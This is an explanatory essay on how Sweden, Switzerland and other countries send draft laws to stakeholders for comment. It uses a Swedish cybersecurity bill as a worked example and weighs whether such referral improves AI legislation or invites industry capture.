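# Formal referral of draft laws to stakeholders, and its use for AI regulation

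## How a draft law is sent out for comment

A referral procedure is a standing rule or practice under which a government sends a draft law to named bodies for written comment before settling the text. Sweden and Switzerland are the main examples. The Swedish procedure is called *remiss*, as is a single round of it. An agency, municipality, union, firm or association that the ministry asks to comment is called a referral body (*remissinstans*). The Swiss equivalent is the *Vernehmlassung*, or "consultation procedure" in official English. Norway, Denmark and Finland have procedures much like Sweden's.

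Laws on AI go through the same process as other laws. The EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, applies directly in every member state, but each state has to supplement it with national law, for instance to name the supervising authorities. In November 2025 Sweden's Ministry of Finance sent out an inquiry report on these national additions for comment. Finansdepartementet's *Betänkandet Anpassningar till AI-förordningen* (2025) lists both Amazon's Swedish company and the Ombudsman for Children among the addressees. Such a round might make AI rules more accurate and easier to accept, but it might also give industry too much influence or take too long. Which of these outcomes is likelier depends a good deal on how the round works, which is easiest to see by following one bill.

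### One Swedish bill

The bill that became Sweden's Cybersecurity Act resembles the Swedish AI bills, although it is not an AI law. Like them, it supplies the national details of a technical piece of EU legislation and affects banks, municipalities and cloud companies. It implements the NIS 2 directive of December 2022, which requires organisations in 18 sectors, from energy to research, to protect their networks and report serious incidents. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to pass the national laws that put the directive into effect.

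The Swedish government often begins work on a large question by appointing a committee of inquiry, a temporary body that investigates the matter and proposes legal text. According to the Ministry of Justice's *The Swedish Law-Making Process* (2016), the government sets the terms of reference and the minister picks the members, who may be experts, officials or politicians, but the committee then works independently. It can consist of one person. In other cases, ministry officials investigate the matter and write a memorandum instead. The government decided on 23 February 2023 to appoint a single investigator on cybersecurity, whose report, *Nya regler om cybersäkerhet* ("New rules on cybersecurity"), came out on 5 March 2024. Both dates come from Gävle kommun's *Yttrande över delbetänkande 2024:18 Nya regler om cybersäkerhet* (2024), one municipality's response in the referral that followed.

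The referral went out the next day. The Ministry of Defence's covering letter, Försvarsdepartementet's *Remiss av delbetänkandet Nya regler om cybersäkerhet* (2024), is nine pages long, and nearly all of it is a list of 213 names. The list includes 30 municipalities, six regions and all 21 county administrative boards. It also includes Apple, Google, Facebook, Ericsson, the security service, several universities, the peat producers' association and a privacy group called Dataskydd.net, but no trade union. The ministry asked for answers by 28 May, a little under twelve weeks later, and warned that it had almost no room for extensions because the directive's deadline was close.

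What the 213 bodies received was the investigator's proposal. The government had not yet taken a position on it, which is normal in Sweden and matters more than it may seem to: ministers can drop or rewrite an idea after referral without retreating from anything they have defended in public. Swedish Government's *Swedish legislation* is frank about this use of the procedure. The answers let ministers gauge how much support they can expect, and if a number of bodies respond unfavourably the government may look for another solution. (A ministry can also send out its own draft bill. It did so in the 2018 migration case described below, with less happy results.)

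Responses to the cybersecurity report were mixed. Gävle endorsed the proposals in part. In SKR's *Delbetänkandet Nya regler om cybersäkerhet* (2024), the association of municipalities and regions accepted that the law should cover its members, but argued that the directive did not require this and advised against the proposal on costs. The Better Regulation Council, a small official body that checks the impact assessments of rules affecting business, concluded in Regelrådet's *Yttrande över Nya regler om cybersäkerhet* that the inquiry's assessment fell short of the legal requirements. The universities' association, SUHF, also responded, although it does not appear on the ministry's list of 6 March. In SUHF's *Yttrande över delbetänkandet Nya regler om cybersäkerhet* (2024), it asked for an exemption and a separate inquiry into universities, and called the proposal a clear case of over-implementing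 EU law.

Officials in the ministry then sort the answers by proposal and summarise them. The summaries appear in the bill, which the government handed to parliament on 9 October 2025, more than sixteen months after the deadline for comments. The bill, Regeringen's *Ett starkt skydd för nätverks- och informationssystem* (2025), is over 400 pages long. For each point, its chapters give the government's proposal, then the inquiry's proposal, then a paragraph on what the referral bodies thought, naming them, and finally the government's reasons.

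For example, the inquiry had proposed "a high level of cybersecurity" as the law's purpose in the opening clause, and several bodies asked what that meant. The government settled on a high level of cybersecurity *in society*, and credited the view to Certezza, a security firm on the list. Certezza also pointed out that under the directive a provider of managed security services must also be a provider of managed IT services, and the government corrected the definition. Svenska kraftnät, the electricity grid operator, objected that the inquiry's definition of "operator" left unclear what sort of activity counted. The government agreed and dropped the definition.

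The government rejected other respondents' requests. Netnod, which runs internet infrastructure, thought the law's name misleading because the law deals with the management of information security, not cybersecurity as a whole. The city of Malmö wanted "information security" in the title. The government replied that the phrase would add nothing. When the main business federation and the trade association TechSverige asked for rules proportionate to those in other EU countries, the government answered that there was no room in this bill for a comparison of all the member states. On the larger issue of scope, many companies and business groups opposed applying the law to an organisation's entire operations, but most county boards supported it, and the government agreed with the boards.

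Before a bill goes to parliament, the government should, in principle, show any major draft to the Council on Legislation (*Lagrådet*), a panel of judges from the two supreme courts. The judges check whether the draft is consistent with the constitution and the rest of the law. The Ministry of Justice notes that the Council only advises. Its opinion on the cybersecurity bill is in an annex, along with the draft the judges saw, the inquiry's original text and the lists of referral bodies, so readers can trace a clause through every version.

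Parliament's part was short by comparison. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity Act (2025:1506) was introduced to Parliament*, the bill arrived on 14 October 2025. The Riksdag's defence committee considered it together with two motions from members, which made eight demands in total, and a few older motions on the same subject. After the committee reports, the chamber votes, and a bill passes by simple majority. The government had proposed that the act take effect on 15 January 2026, about fifteen months after the EU's deadline.

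### Who has to ask and who has to answer

The Swedish duty to consult comes from the constitution. Chapter 7, article 2 of the Instrument of Government requires the government, when preparing its business, to obtain the information and opinions it needs from the authorities concerned. To the extent necessary, it must also consult municipalities and give associations and individuals an opportunity to comment. The article doesn't list specific bodies or set a time limit. By custom, bodies "normally" have at least three months to respond, according to the Riksdag's guide, *Makes laws*.

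Agencies under the government have to answer, but Statsrådsberedningen's *Svara på remiss* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office's guide for referral bodies, allows them to reply that they have no comment if they add a short reason. For everybody else on the list, including municipalities and companies, answering is voluntary. People who are not on the list may also write in, and the government can take their arguments into account. In the cybersecurity bill, for example, it considered and rejected an argument from the law firm Kahn Pedersen, which was not among the 213 on the list.

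Two answers to the AI report show the difference between having a duty to reply and being invited to. The Stockholm county administrative board, an agency, replied in one sentence that it had no comments (Länsstyrelsen i Stockholm, *Remiss om Betänkandet Anpassningar till AI-förordningen*, 2026). The engineering consultancy Sweco declined the ministry's invitation because it could not spare the resources for a thorough answer. Presumably many others on such lists decline for the same reason without writing to say so.

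According to the guide, a referral body should state outright whether it endorses a proposal (*tillstyrker*) or advises against it (*avstyrker*), and give its reasons. It should state any doubts clearly, and if it disagrees with the cost estimates, it should supply its own. It should not summarise the report back to the ministry. Berglöf, Settergren and Sundström (2024) interviewed officials at twelve agencies and analysed the text of thousands of answers. The officials regarded the work as important and gave it priority, yet the answers often lacked clarity and argument. The researchers proposed, among other things, stricter advice from the Prime Minister's Office, and the guide's February 2026 revision clarified how referral bodies should express their positions.

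A Swedish court may refuse to apply a law if parliament or government disregarded the prescribed procedure "in some important respect" when making it. *MIG 2018:18* (2018), a judgment of the Migration Court of Appeal (Migrationsöverdomstolen), shows how little this protects against a skipped or rushed referral. The case concerned a law that let certain young asylum seekers stay in Sweden to finish upper secondary school. The ministry gave referral bodies three weeks to comment. Some of them pointed out that the draft departed from the rule that applicants for such permits must establish their identity, so the ministry wrote a new paragraph lowering the standard of proof. The Migration Agency was the only referral body to see the new paragraph before the draft went to the Council on Legislation, which found this preparation unacceptable. Parliament's finance committee then gathered some more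 opinions, and parliament passed the law.

A migration court in Malmö refused to apply the paragraph, but the appeal court reversed that decision in September 2018. It reasoned that the duty to consult is not absolute, since the constitution requires opinions only where the government needs them and prescribes no particular form. It also called for special caution, partly because the dispute was about how parliament and government organise their own work, and partly because the rule benefited a vulnerable group and restricted nobody's constitutional rights. The round had lasted three weeks and most referral bodies never saw the key paragraph, yet this did not amount to an important breach, so governments have a lot of room in how they consult. A challenge is still possible in theory, and a worse case might succeed.

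### The Swiss version

Switzerland wrote its procedure down in much more detail. Article 147 of the Federal Constitution requires that the cantons, the political parties and interested groups be invited to comment on important legislation, other projects of substantial impact and significant treaties. The Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on the Consultation Procedure* (2005) sets out the rest, and its latest amendment took effect on 4 December 2023.

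Under Article 2 of the act, the procedure is meant to establish whether a project is materially accurate, whether it is feasible to implement, and whether the public will accept it. Feasibility is particularly important in Switzerland because the cantons carry out much of federal law. Public acceptance is too, because opponents of a new act can force a popular vote on it.

The list of invitees is partly fixed. The authority in charge must invite:

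- the cantonal governments
- the parties represented in the federal parliament
- the national umbrella organisations of communes, cities and mountain regions
- the national umbrella organisations of the economic sector
- the government's standing expert committees (the "extra-parliamentary committees") and any other interest groups relevant to the case

The Federal Chancellery keeps the register for the first four of these, so officials can choose freely only for the last. Replying is voluntary and open to anyone. Philippe Schwab, then secretary general of the Swiss parliament, adds in *Taking account of interest groups when preparing legislation* (2017) that nationality and domicile make no difference. He counted 80 to 120 consultations a year.

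Participants get the draft text and an explanatory report. In Switzerland the draft usually comes from the government itself, whereas a Swedish referral usually contains a proposal from an inquiry. Swiss parliamentary committees that write their own bills must follow the same rules. The consultation period is at least three months, plus three weeks if it includes 15 July to 15 August, two weeks if it includes Christmas and New Year, and one week if it includes Easter. If a project cannot wait, the authority may exceptionally shorten the period, but it must explain the urgency to those it consults.

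An authority can omit the consultation only on one of three grounds and with a well-founded justification. The first is that the project mainly concerns the organisation or procedures of federal authorities. The second is that no new findings are likely because the positions of the interested groups are already known, typically from an earlier consultation on the same subject. The third, which Parliament added in 2023 in a package of reforms for crises, covers urgent federal acts and emergency ordinances, but the authority must still consult the cantons and the groups most affected "if possible". The second ground is the most important to monitor for AI, because officials could decide that they already know what the software industry thinks, although the positions people took on last year's systems may be a poor guide to their views on this year's.

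When the comment period ends, the authority must consider and evaluate the opinions and summarise them in a report. The opinions and the report are public. According to Schwab, some drafts are dropped at this point because the responses suggest a better way to reach the same goal or show that the text would not pass parliament, let alone a referendum. Schwab also argues that the procedure saves parliament time later.

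### Norway, Denmark and Finland

The other Nordic countries use the same procedure under lighter rules. In Norway, the government's own Instructions for Official Studies require a *høring* on a draft act. The comment period is normally three months and must be at least six weeks, but a ministry may skip the consultation if it would be impracticable or clearly unnecessary. As in Sweden, the document sent out is often the report of an appointed committee.

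Neither the Danish constitution nor a general statute requires consultation on draft laws. Ministries send out their own draft bills and publish them on a public portal, and under official guidance they should aim to allow about four weeks for comment. They customarily pass the responses to the parliamentary committee with a memorandum commenting on them, so that members see the objections next to the official reply.

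The Finnish government's guide for ministries sets a minimum comment period of six weeks, or eight for large projects. Ministries publish their requests for comment on a website where anyone can respond, then summarise the responses.

### How this differs from American and EU consultation

American readers will think of notice and comment, the procedure under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. A federal agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from anyone, often for 30 to 60 days, and must consider them before it issues the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. Courts have interpreted the act to require that an agency respond to significant comments and that the final rule be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposed one; otherwise the agency must ask for comments again. The Swedish identity paragraph of 2018 would have had difficulty meeting that test. But notice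 and comment applies to rules that agencies make under existing statutes, so Congress can pass an AI act without asking anyone for comments.

The European Commission has a treaty duty to consult widely before it proposes legislation. It mostly uses open calls and questionnaires on its website, usually before there is a legal text to read. *Europa på remiss*, a study from the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies (SIEPS), describes these consultations as a new system resembling the remiss. It concludes that the system needed further development and that more should be known about the effects of the responses.

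| | Who gets an invitation | Who must answer | What text they see | Must the authority give reasons? | Can a court enforce the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sweden** | Bodies on a list the ministry draws up; anyone may write in | Government agencies | Usually an inquiry's report with draft law | In practice yes, point by point in the bill | In theory; the 2018 ruling leaves little room |
| **Switzerland** | Cantons, parties, umbrella organisations, other interested groups; anyone may write in | Nobody | Draft law with explanatory report | It must evaluate the opinions and publish a summary, but need not answer each one | Not for federal acts, which courts must apply |
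| **Norway, Denmark, Finland** | Bodies the ministry selects; anyone may write in | No outside body | Committee report or ministry draft | A summary or comments, by custom and guidance | Not for draft acts |
| **US notice and comment** | Everyone, by public notice | Nobody | Proposed agency rule | Yes, including replies to significant comments | Yes; courts can strike down the rule |
| **European Commission** | Everyone, through a website | Nobody | Usually a questionnaire or outline | It publishes a summary | Barely; the Commission's detailed standards are not binding |

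The table shows a trade-off between enforcement in court and direct requests for comment. The American procedure is the only one that courts can strongly enforce, but it doesn't ask any particular person or body to comment. The Swedish procedure has a weak legal guarantee, but it sends the text to a named official at the data protection authority and obliges the authority to respond. For a technical subject, a direct request may be worth more than strong enforcement, because a public notice reaches the people who already watch for such notices, and they tend to be people whose employers pay them to do so.

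### Capture and legitimacy

That last worry is called regulatory capture, which means that the regulated industry, by its own action, steers regulation away from the public interest and towards itself. A company that gets a change it asked for has not necessarily captured the regulation. Certezza's correction to the cybersecurity bill, for instance, brought the Swedish text closer to the directive. To show capture, one has to show that the rule got worse for the public and that the industry's efforts are the reason. This is hard because people disagree about what the public interest was.

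A subtler form is information capture, an idea from the American legal scholar Wendy Wagner, in which a participant gains control over a rule through the volume and technical complexity of what it submits. The material may all be accurate, but officials cannot get through it all, opponents without their own engineers drop out, and the rule ends up written in the terms of whoever submitted the most. AI regulation seems vulnerable to this because developers know far more about their systems than any ministry does.

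Referral can also give a law legitimacy, meaning roughly that people accept it as binding even when they dislike it. Political scientists distinguish three sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy depends on who had a say, so the universities may accept a cybersecurity law more easily because the ministry asked for their views. Throughput legitimacy depends on how fair and open the process was, and would suffer if the ministry hid the answers or ignored them without explanation. Output legitimacy depends on how well the law works, regardless of who took part. A law can have one kind of legitimacy and lack another. A ministry could consult hundreds of bodies and publish every answer, yet still produce a law that fails to stop any attacks, while a few specialists working in private might write a more effective law that nobody else feels bound by.

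## The case for referring AI bills

Swedish defenders of referral tend to describe it as protection against bad laws. Sundström (2026), in *Försvaret av lagen* ("The defence of the law"), compares lawmaking to a series of defensive lines, with inquiries and referral at the front. Behind them come joint preparation by the ministries, the Council on Legislation, the parliamentary committees, and finally the courts and agencies, which may refuse to apply a law that conflicts with the constitution. Sundström believes the early lines were always the strong ones and were usually enough.

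There are four arguments for referring AI bills to stakeholders, and one can fail while the others hold. Outside readers find errors that no ministry could find alone. Bodies that must apply a law can say whether it is workable. Ministers hear about opposition early enough to respond. Referral also puts stakeholders' views on the public record.

### Errors a ministry would miss

Suppose a bill requires hospitals to keep complete logs of any AI system that helps diagnose patients. The officials who drafted it may know the EU AI Act well, but no single office knows everything needed to assess the bill. The data protection authority would notice that the logs contain health data, which hospitals may not keep for longer than they need. The medical products agency would know whether the rules for medical devices already require manufacturers to build in such logs. A court could say whether the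 logs would be useful as evidence in a malpractice case, and a developer could say that its system doesn't record half of what the bill requires.

The main reason to think that formal referral suits AI bills is that a general AI law touches more fields than most technical laws do. It affects data protection, product safety, medicine, policing and the courts, as well as the firms that build and buy the systems. A ministry can't employ specialists in all of these fields, and it may not even know whom to ask. When Switzerland revised its data protection act, the justice department invited 65 organisations to comment, and another 164 organisations and people commented without being invited.

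Referral can also make a ministry less dependent on developers for its knowledge of AI. A ministry that just looks for AI experts will hear a great deal from developers, whereas the Swedish procedure also requires answers from agencies that have nothing to sell. *Demokrati på remiss* (Eriksson, Lemne and Pålsson 1999), a study for a government inquiry into Swedish democracy, examined 125 referrals from 1997 and early 1998. State agencies answered 93% of the referrals they received and sent 65% of all responses. They also sent 15% of the uninvited responses, which suggests that ministries sometimes overlook agencies with something to say.

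The figures are old, and agencies have interests of their own. A police authority that comments on facial recognition, for example, is commenting on its own tools. Agencies also spend up to about a billion kronor a year on referral work, according to a high estimate by Berglöf and colleagues. Still, it is hard to think of another arrangement that produces this much written criticism from people the industry doesn't pay.

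Having many reviewers helps most when they read a draft independently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a draft contains a flaw and each reviewer has a 10% chance of spotting it. If 20 reviewers read the draft independently, the chance that at least one spots the flaw is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If all 20 rely on the same source, such as a trade association's memo, they will mostly miss whatever its author missed, and their combined chance will be little better than 10%.

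Real cases fall somewhere in between. If the 20 reviewers form four camps, each of which copies a single analysis, they catch the flaw 34% of the time, while five reviewers who each do their own reading catch it 41% of the time. The number of independent readings therefore matters more than the number of reviewers, and a ministry shouldn't put too much weight on a long list of respondents if many of them belong to the same associations or use the same law firm.

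Expertise can matter even more than either. A single specialist with a 90% chance of spotting the flaw does slightly better than all 20 independent generalists. But if nobody is looking for a kind of flaw, adding readers barely helps. If 20 independent reviewers each had a 0.5% chance of spotting it, they would still all miss it nine times out of ten.

Something like this seems to have happened in Sweden. Eriksson and colleagues took ten inquiry reports that an earlier evaluation had criticised for serious weaknesses in their methods and analysis, and read the referral responses to see who had noticed. Almost nobody had, though the courts and other legal bodies did check the legal drafting properly. The sample is small, and the researchers picked these reports because they were bad, but the result counts against any claim that referral catches errors in general, rather than the errors that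 someone on the referral list has the job of finding.

One proposed remedy is for ministries to put particular questions to particular bodies, as was once more common. Only seven of the 122 covering letters examined contained such questions. This would take little effort for an AI bill. The ministry could, for example, ask a university to check the evidence on error rates and ask the courts administration about appeals, while leaving both free to comment on the rest.

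### Whether the law can be applied

An error-free clause can still be unworkable, for example if it gives a supervisory task to an authority that has nobody to do it. The Swiss procedure tests for this, among other things. Schwab notes that even an ordinance, which the government issues without parliament, must go out for consultation if bodies outside the federal administration will implement a significant part of it.

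In Sweden, municipalities run the schools and social services, and regions run the hospitals, so a large share of any rules on public-sector AI will apply to them. A bill might require municipalities to give certain information to people whose benefit applications are sorted by software. A small municipality that has bought such software can tell the ministry whether the supplier provides that information. The ministry could find this out only by asking, and it is better to ask before the law takes effect.

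The evidence on whether referral bodies run this test is mixed. Eriksson and colleagues closely read about 350 responses. The average response was three pages long, nearly half gave no reasons for their position, and very few analysed a proposal's consequences. Such analyses were rarest where an inquiry covered a wide area and made few concrete proposals. But in the ten weak reports, the agencies most directly affected gave the fullest responses, as defenders of referral would hope.

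The argument for referral is strongest for drafts that are concrete enough to try out. A municipality can't test a bill that only tells public bodies to use AI "responsibly". If the bill says that a named official must be able to explain every automated refusal within two weeks, the municipality can check whether it has enough officials to comply and report that in its reply.

### Opposition that surfaces early

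Schwab, as head of the Swiss parliament's administration, argues that consultation saves time, though he grants that it may look like a complicated way of slowing things down. He says it "expedites and improves the quality of the work of parliament" because bills that are incomplete, unenforceable or irrelevant don't reach parliament. Members also learn where the disagreements lie before they start. Sägesser (2004) similarly argues in *The Consultation Procedure in Switzerland* that parliament knows the prevailing opinions and doesn't have to speculate about them.

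The speculation would be risky because of the referendum. Opponents of a new Swiss act have 100 days to collect 50,000 signatures, and if they succeed, the act can't take effect until voters approve it. Schwab describes consultation and referendum as related stages of one process. Consultation "anticipates and neutralises opposition", because an influential group has much less desire to fight a bill that addresses its main concern. *Citizen participation through direct legislation* (Kübler, 2024) describes the same mechanism. The government pays particular attention to organisations with the resources to launch a referendum or campaign in one, and if they object strongly, it often softens the draft before parliament sees it.

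The voting record fits this account. According to Kübler, Swiss governments won 30% of these optional referendums in the nineteenth century, 44% between 1901 and 1960, and 68% between 1961 and 2020. In the last decade, opponents forced a vote on about 5% of acts and voters approved more than 70% of those, so voters rejected fewer than 2% of all acts. An older Swissinfo count, covering the years since 1874, put the figure at about 3%.

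Consultation alone doesn't explain this. The liberals who dominated the early governments also brought their opponents into the cabinet, beginning with a conservative minister in 1892, and the same four large parties have shared power since 1959 with only small interruptions. Kübler treats both consultation and power-sharing as responses to the referendum, and there is no way to test what either would have done alone. Schwab gives no figures for the time saved, and he means parliament's time, not the total time from first draft to law.

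The method sometimes fails, including on digital matters. The Swiss government held a consultation on its plan for electronic identity in 2017, but voters rejected the act by a wide margin in March 2021, largely because private companies would have issued the IDs.

In Sweden the argument is weaker, since opponents can't force a popular vote on an ordinary law. Referral still gives ministers an early warning of opposition, but they have much less to fear from it. Novak and Sundström (2026), in *Skymningsläge*, a think-tank report made with a trade union and very critical of the government of 2022–2026, note that most Swedish bills have passed parliament unchanged and credit thorough preparation. But Sundström's own article gives another explanation, which is that parties friendly to the government usually hold the majority in the committees and party discipline is strong. A bill may therefore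 pass unchanged because it has the votes, whether or not it was well prepared.

Winning over opponents also has a drawback, because the groups that can collect 50,000 signatures don't necessarily have the best objections. A business federation or a large consumer group could threaten a referendum on an AI act. Most people turned down by a faulty hiring system would struggle to do the same, because they don't know they were affected.

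### A public record

Even a response that doesn't change the bill creates a written record. Sägesser values consultation because it opens up a process that officials otherwise conduct behind closed doors. The Swiss authorities could once consult through a conference, but Switzerland abolished that option in 2016 because, as Schwab explains, it limited how many could take part. Switzerland now consults only in writing.

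Eriksson and colleagues considered public access to the responses one of referral's chief democratic values, because it lets journalists use the answers to examine a proposal and gives newer associations, such as those of immigrants, a channel to ministries they have no regular contact with. In the 1990s access was limited in practice, and even the researchers had trouble getting hold of the responses. They proposed putting all responses online, which the government now generally does. Statsrådsberedningen also asks referral bodies to write responses that journalists and the interested public can follow.

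The written record is useful for AI bills in particular because companies make technical claims that officials cannot check, for instance that a certain safety test is impossible or would take years to build. When a company has to make such a claim in a written response rather than a private meeting, a competitor, a university department or the data protection authority can read it and object. Anyone can also go back to the claim five years later to see whether it was true.

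Swedish judges read this material too. *(Absence of) Omnibus Legislation in Sweden*, a chapter on how Swedish laws are drafted, quotes the political scientist Olof Petersson comparing the weight judges give to a law's preparatory documents, which include the results of the referral, with the weight they give to earlier judgments. AI laws contain many terms that no court has tested, such as "significant risk" or "meaningful oversight". If an agency asks what such a term covers and the government answers, the published exchange could settle a case.

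The record is incomplete because it holds only what people chose to send, and referral doesn't stop ministers from meeting companies privately. The European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026) notes new Swedish legislation that introduces a mandatory lobbying register, an attempt to narrow that gap.

### Does it only work in small, consensual countries?

A sceptic could accept all four arguments but reply that they hold only in places like Sweden and Switzerland. Both countries are small, rich and known for compromise, and both have a history of corporatism, in which the state bargains with a few large organisations, typically unions and employers, which then help to carry out what was agreed. The American political scientist Peter Katzenstein argued in the 1980s that small European states developed this habit because they depended on world markets and couldn't risk long fights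 at home. Referral looks like part of the same tradition, so a large and polarised country might adopt the procedure and get little from it beyond the written responses.

Swiss history suggests that the institutions came before the consensus. The country fought a civil war in 1847, and for decades afterwards the losing side used the referendum to block the winners' laws. Formal consultation came in the first half of the twentieth century, as one of the ways governments learned to get laws past hostile voters. In Kübler's account, the institutions produced the consensus. But most of the pressure to compromise came from the referendum, so a country that adopted consultation without it would be adopting the weaker of the two institutions.

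Sweden offers a different test, because corporatism has declined there. In the early 1990s the employers' confederation withdrew its representatives from the boards of state agencies. Governments used to appoint committees in which the parties could work out a deal, but about three quarters of inquiries now consist of one person, usually a judge or senior civil servant, according to Petersson in *(Absence of) Omnibus Legislation in Sweden*. Lundberg's *En försumbar arena* examined referral in nine policy fields between 1964 and 2009 and found that voluntary organisations made up a falling share of the bodies taking part, while more of them chose not to answer.

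Referral has survived the decline of corporatism, which suggests that it doesn't depend on it. In the late 1990s the largest union confederation, LO, was on 70% of the referral lists that Eriksson and colleagues studied. The 2024 cybersecurity referral produced corrections with no trade union on the list. One bill on a technical subject can't prove much, but the procedure evidently works without the old bargaining partners. However, Lundberg found that conflict-oriented organisations became fewer, so Swedish referrals may be calm partly because those organisations have left.

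Some of the four arguments depend on consensus more than others. A government that dislikes compromise still has reason to want accurate definitions and workable rules, and a public record is probably worth more where people distrust each other. The United States, which is neither small nor consensual, has collected written comments on agency rules since 1946. The argument that referral reduces opposition transfers least well to other countries, because it relies on opponents who can credibly threaten the law and are willing to settle.

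Referral does seem to need a government that believes the objections are honest, and that belief has recently been scarce in Sweden. Sundström describes complaints about short deadlines and ignored responses, and quotes Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson telling a parliamentary committee in April 2026 that those who most dislike his government's criminal policy also object most to its procedures. The leader of the Sweden Democrats, the second-largest party, reportedly wanted to halve the time it takes to make a law. The European Commission also reports concern among some stakeholders that the faster pace of lawmaking makes it harder for the public to take part and may lower the quality of laws. A minister who thinks an agency's criticism is politically motivated has little reason to read it carefully, even if it points out many errors. Referral will therefore probably work better for AI bills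 on certifying medical software than for those on police use of facial recognition, where the agencies' comments would be drawn into the dispute over crime.

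## The objection that referral favours industry or is only for show

Critics of consultation often complain both that the organisations with the most money have too much influence, because they write the best comments, and that the government makes up its mind before it asks. Both complaints can't be true of the same comment, because a company gains no influence from a comment that ministers ignore. The remedies also conflict. A government might give comments less weight where firms win through them, but that would make things worse where it already ignores comments.

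### Why firms write in and the public doesn't

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group whose members each have a lot at stake tends to organise better than a large group whose members each have little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule on automated credit scoring would cost five lenders 20 million kronor each and save five million borrowers 40 kronor each. The borrowers would gain 200 million kronor, twice what the lenders would lose. Suppose also that a thorough response to the ministry costs 200,000 kronor to write and has a 2% chance of stopping the rule. That chance is worth 400,000 kronor to each lender, so a single lender would pay for the response alone, while a borrower with only 40 kronor at stake would not.

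The borrowers could share the cost for a few hundredths of a krona each, but all of them would benefit from the rule whether or not they paid, so most would leave it to the others. Olson thought large groups overcome this problem mainly when they can compel people to join or can offer members something outsiders don't get, such as insurance or legal help. An association that already exists for such reasons can write a response at little extra cost.

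Olson's argument therefore applies more strongly to American notice and comment, where everyone has to come forward unasked, than to Sweden or Switzerland, where the ministry writes to existing associations. Swedish agencies don't face the problem, since they have to answer. But an invitation doesn't cover the cost of writing a response, and some groups, such as people refused a loan by a bank's software, usually have no association for the ministry to invite.

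George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, used similar reasoning in 1971 to explain regulation itself. The state can tax, subsidise or ban, so he called it a "potential resource or threat to every industry" (quoted in *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive*). Industries want favours from the state and politicians want votes and money, so they trade. Established firms typically want protection from newcomers, for example through expensive licences. Stigler concluded that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and get it designed for their benefit.

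If that were true of AI, the largest developers would be asking for licences that small rivals couldn't afford. Some people accuse them of this, but most of the AI policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. The paper reports 17 interviews, mostly with Americans, and none of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and one of those thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs billions of dollars.

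Stigler's theory also has a gap that matters for referral. According to the Chicago-based economics publication ProMarket, Sam Peltzman, who developed the theory further, admits that it has no role for public interest groups, although groups such as Greenpeace have plainly influenced environmental rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that people whose position AI threatens, as well as the regulated industry, could bend the rules. Referral lists include many professional associations. If a medical association asked for a doctor to approve every automated diagnosis, the ministry would have trouble telling whether the association wanted to protect patients or doctors' jobs.

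### Winning by volume

In Stigler's account, industry wins because officials or politicians get something in return. Other scholars think industry can also win by persuading regulators to think the way it does. They call this cultural capture, and Engstrom (2013) describes it as a "creeping colonization of ideas". Wendy Wagner's information capture requires neither such a reward nor such persuasion, and can happen even when officials are honest and determined to resist.

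Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, explains how commenting can favour industry in American rulemaking, with pollution and toxics rules as the main example. The process starts because the law requires an agency to consider every comment but lets commenters send as much as they like, without bearing the burden this puts on the agency. Appeal courts, by contrast, limit the length of briefs, so lawyers have to decide what matters before they file. Wagner calls the absence of such limits "filter failure".

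A company with engineers and lawyers can then send long technical comments and follow them with calls, meetings, memos and petitions. An environmental group has to read this material to answer it, so each submission raises the group's costs. The benefit of taking part also falls, because the argument has moved to details that the group can't easily explain to its donors. Eventually the group gives up, perhaps halfway through, and the agency loses the people who would have told it which claims to doubt. The agency still has a tight deadline, and the side that supplied most of its file is threatening to sue, so it will probably concede some points, though not all.

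Wagner adds that the company's lawyers may be thorough because they know the courts reward a full record, not because the company is trying to manipulate anyone.

Two parts of this mechanism are weaker in Sweden. Companies are unlikely to get a law overturned on the grounds that the ministry mishandled their comments, and the responses that Eriksson and colleagues read in the 1990s averaged three pages. But Wagner notes that a government can overload people too. A small association that has three months to respond to an inquiry report of several hundred pages may drop out before any company has commented.

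There is also little evidence yet that companies overload officials on AI. The idea came up in only one of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues held, in reference to the many industry comments on a risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that comments alone overload officials.

### When the firms hold the facts

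The more serious worry about AI is that companies have too much control over what others can find out about their models. A regulator that wants to know how often a model gives dangerous medical advice, for example, needs access to the model, computers to run it on and people who can design the tests. The developer has all of these. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists this gap in knowledge, along with fast innovation and concentrated resources, among the conditions that make capture more likely.

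This weakens the argument that a data protection authority, having nothing to sell, can independently check what developers tell the ministry. If the authority's figures come from the developers, it can check little beyond their reasoning.

In nine of the interviews, experts told Wei and colleagues that companies manage information to their advantage. One cited OpenAI, which disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Companies can also choose which facts to volunteer, such as examples of beneficial use. A former congressional staffer said companies like to have their fights "in the technical weeds", and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. Officials may occasionally win such an argument, but the other side can always produce more numbers.

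Agenda-setting, which means influencing what officials think the problem is, came up in even more of the interviews, 15 out of 17. For instance, a company might publish its own safety policy and present it as the obvious model for a law. If a ministry accepts that model before it drafts the bill, the referral bodies will argue over the details of an approach the company chose.

Companies also pay for research that regulators and referral bodies read. University departments often can't afford the computing power to study the largest models, so they work with firms that can. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) found that the number of AI papers with Big Tech funding is growing, and that these papers are cited more than others but are more insular in what they cite. The funding doesn't make their results wrong, and the companies may simply be funding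 good researchers. But a university's referral response may be less independent of industry than it looks, even if no lobbyist has contacted the university.

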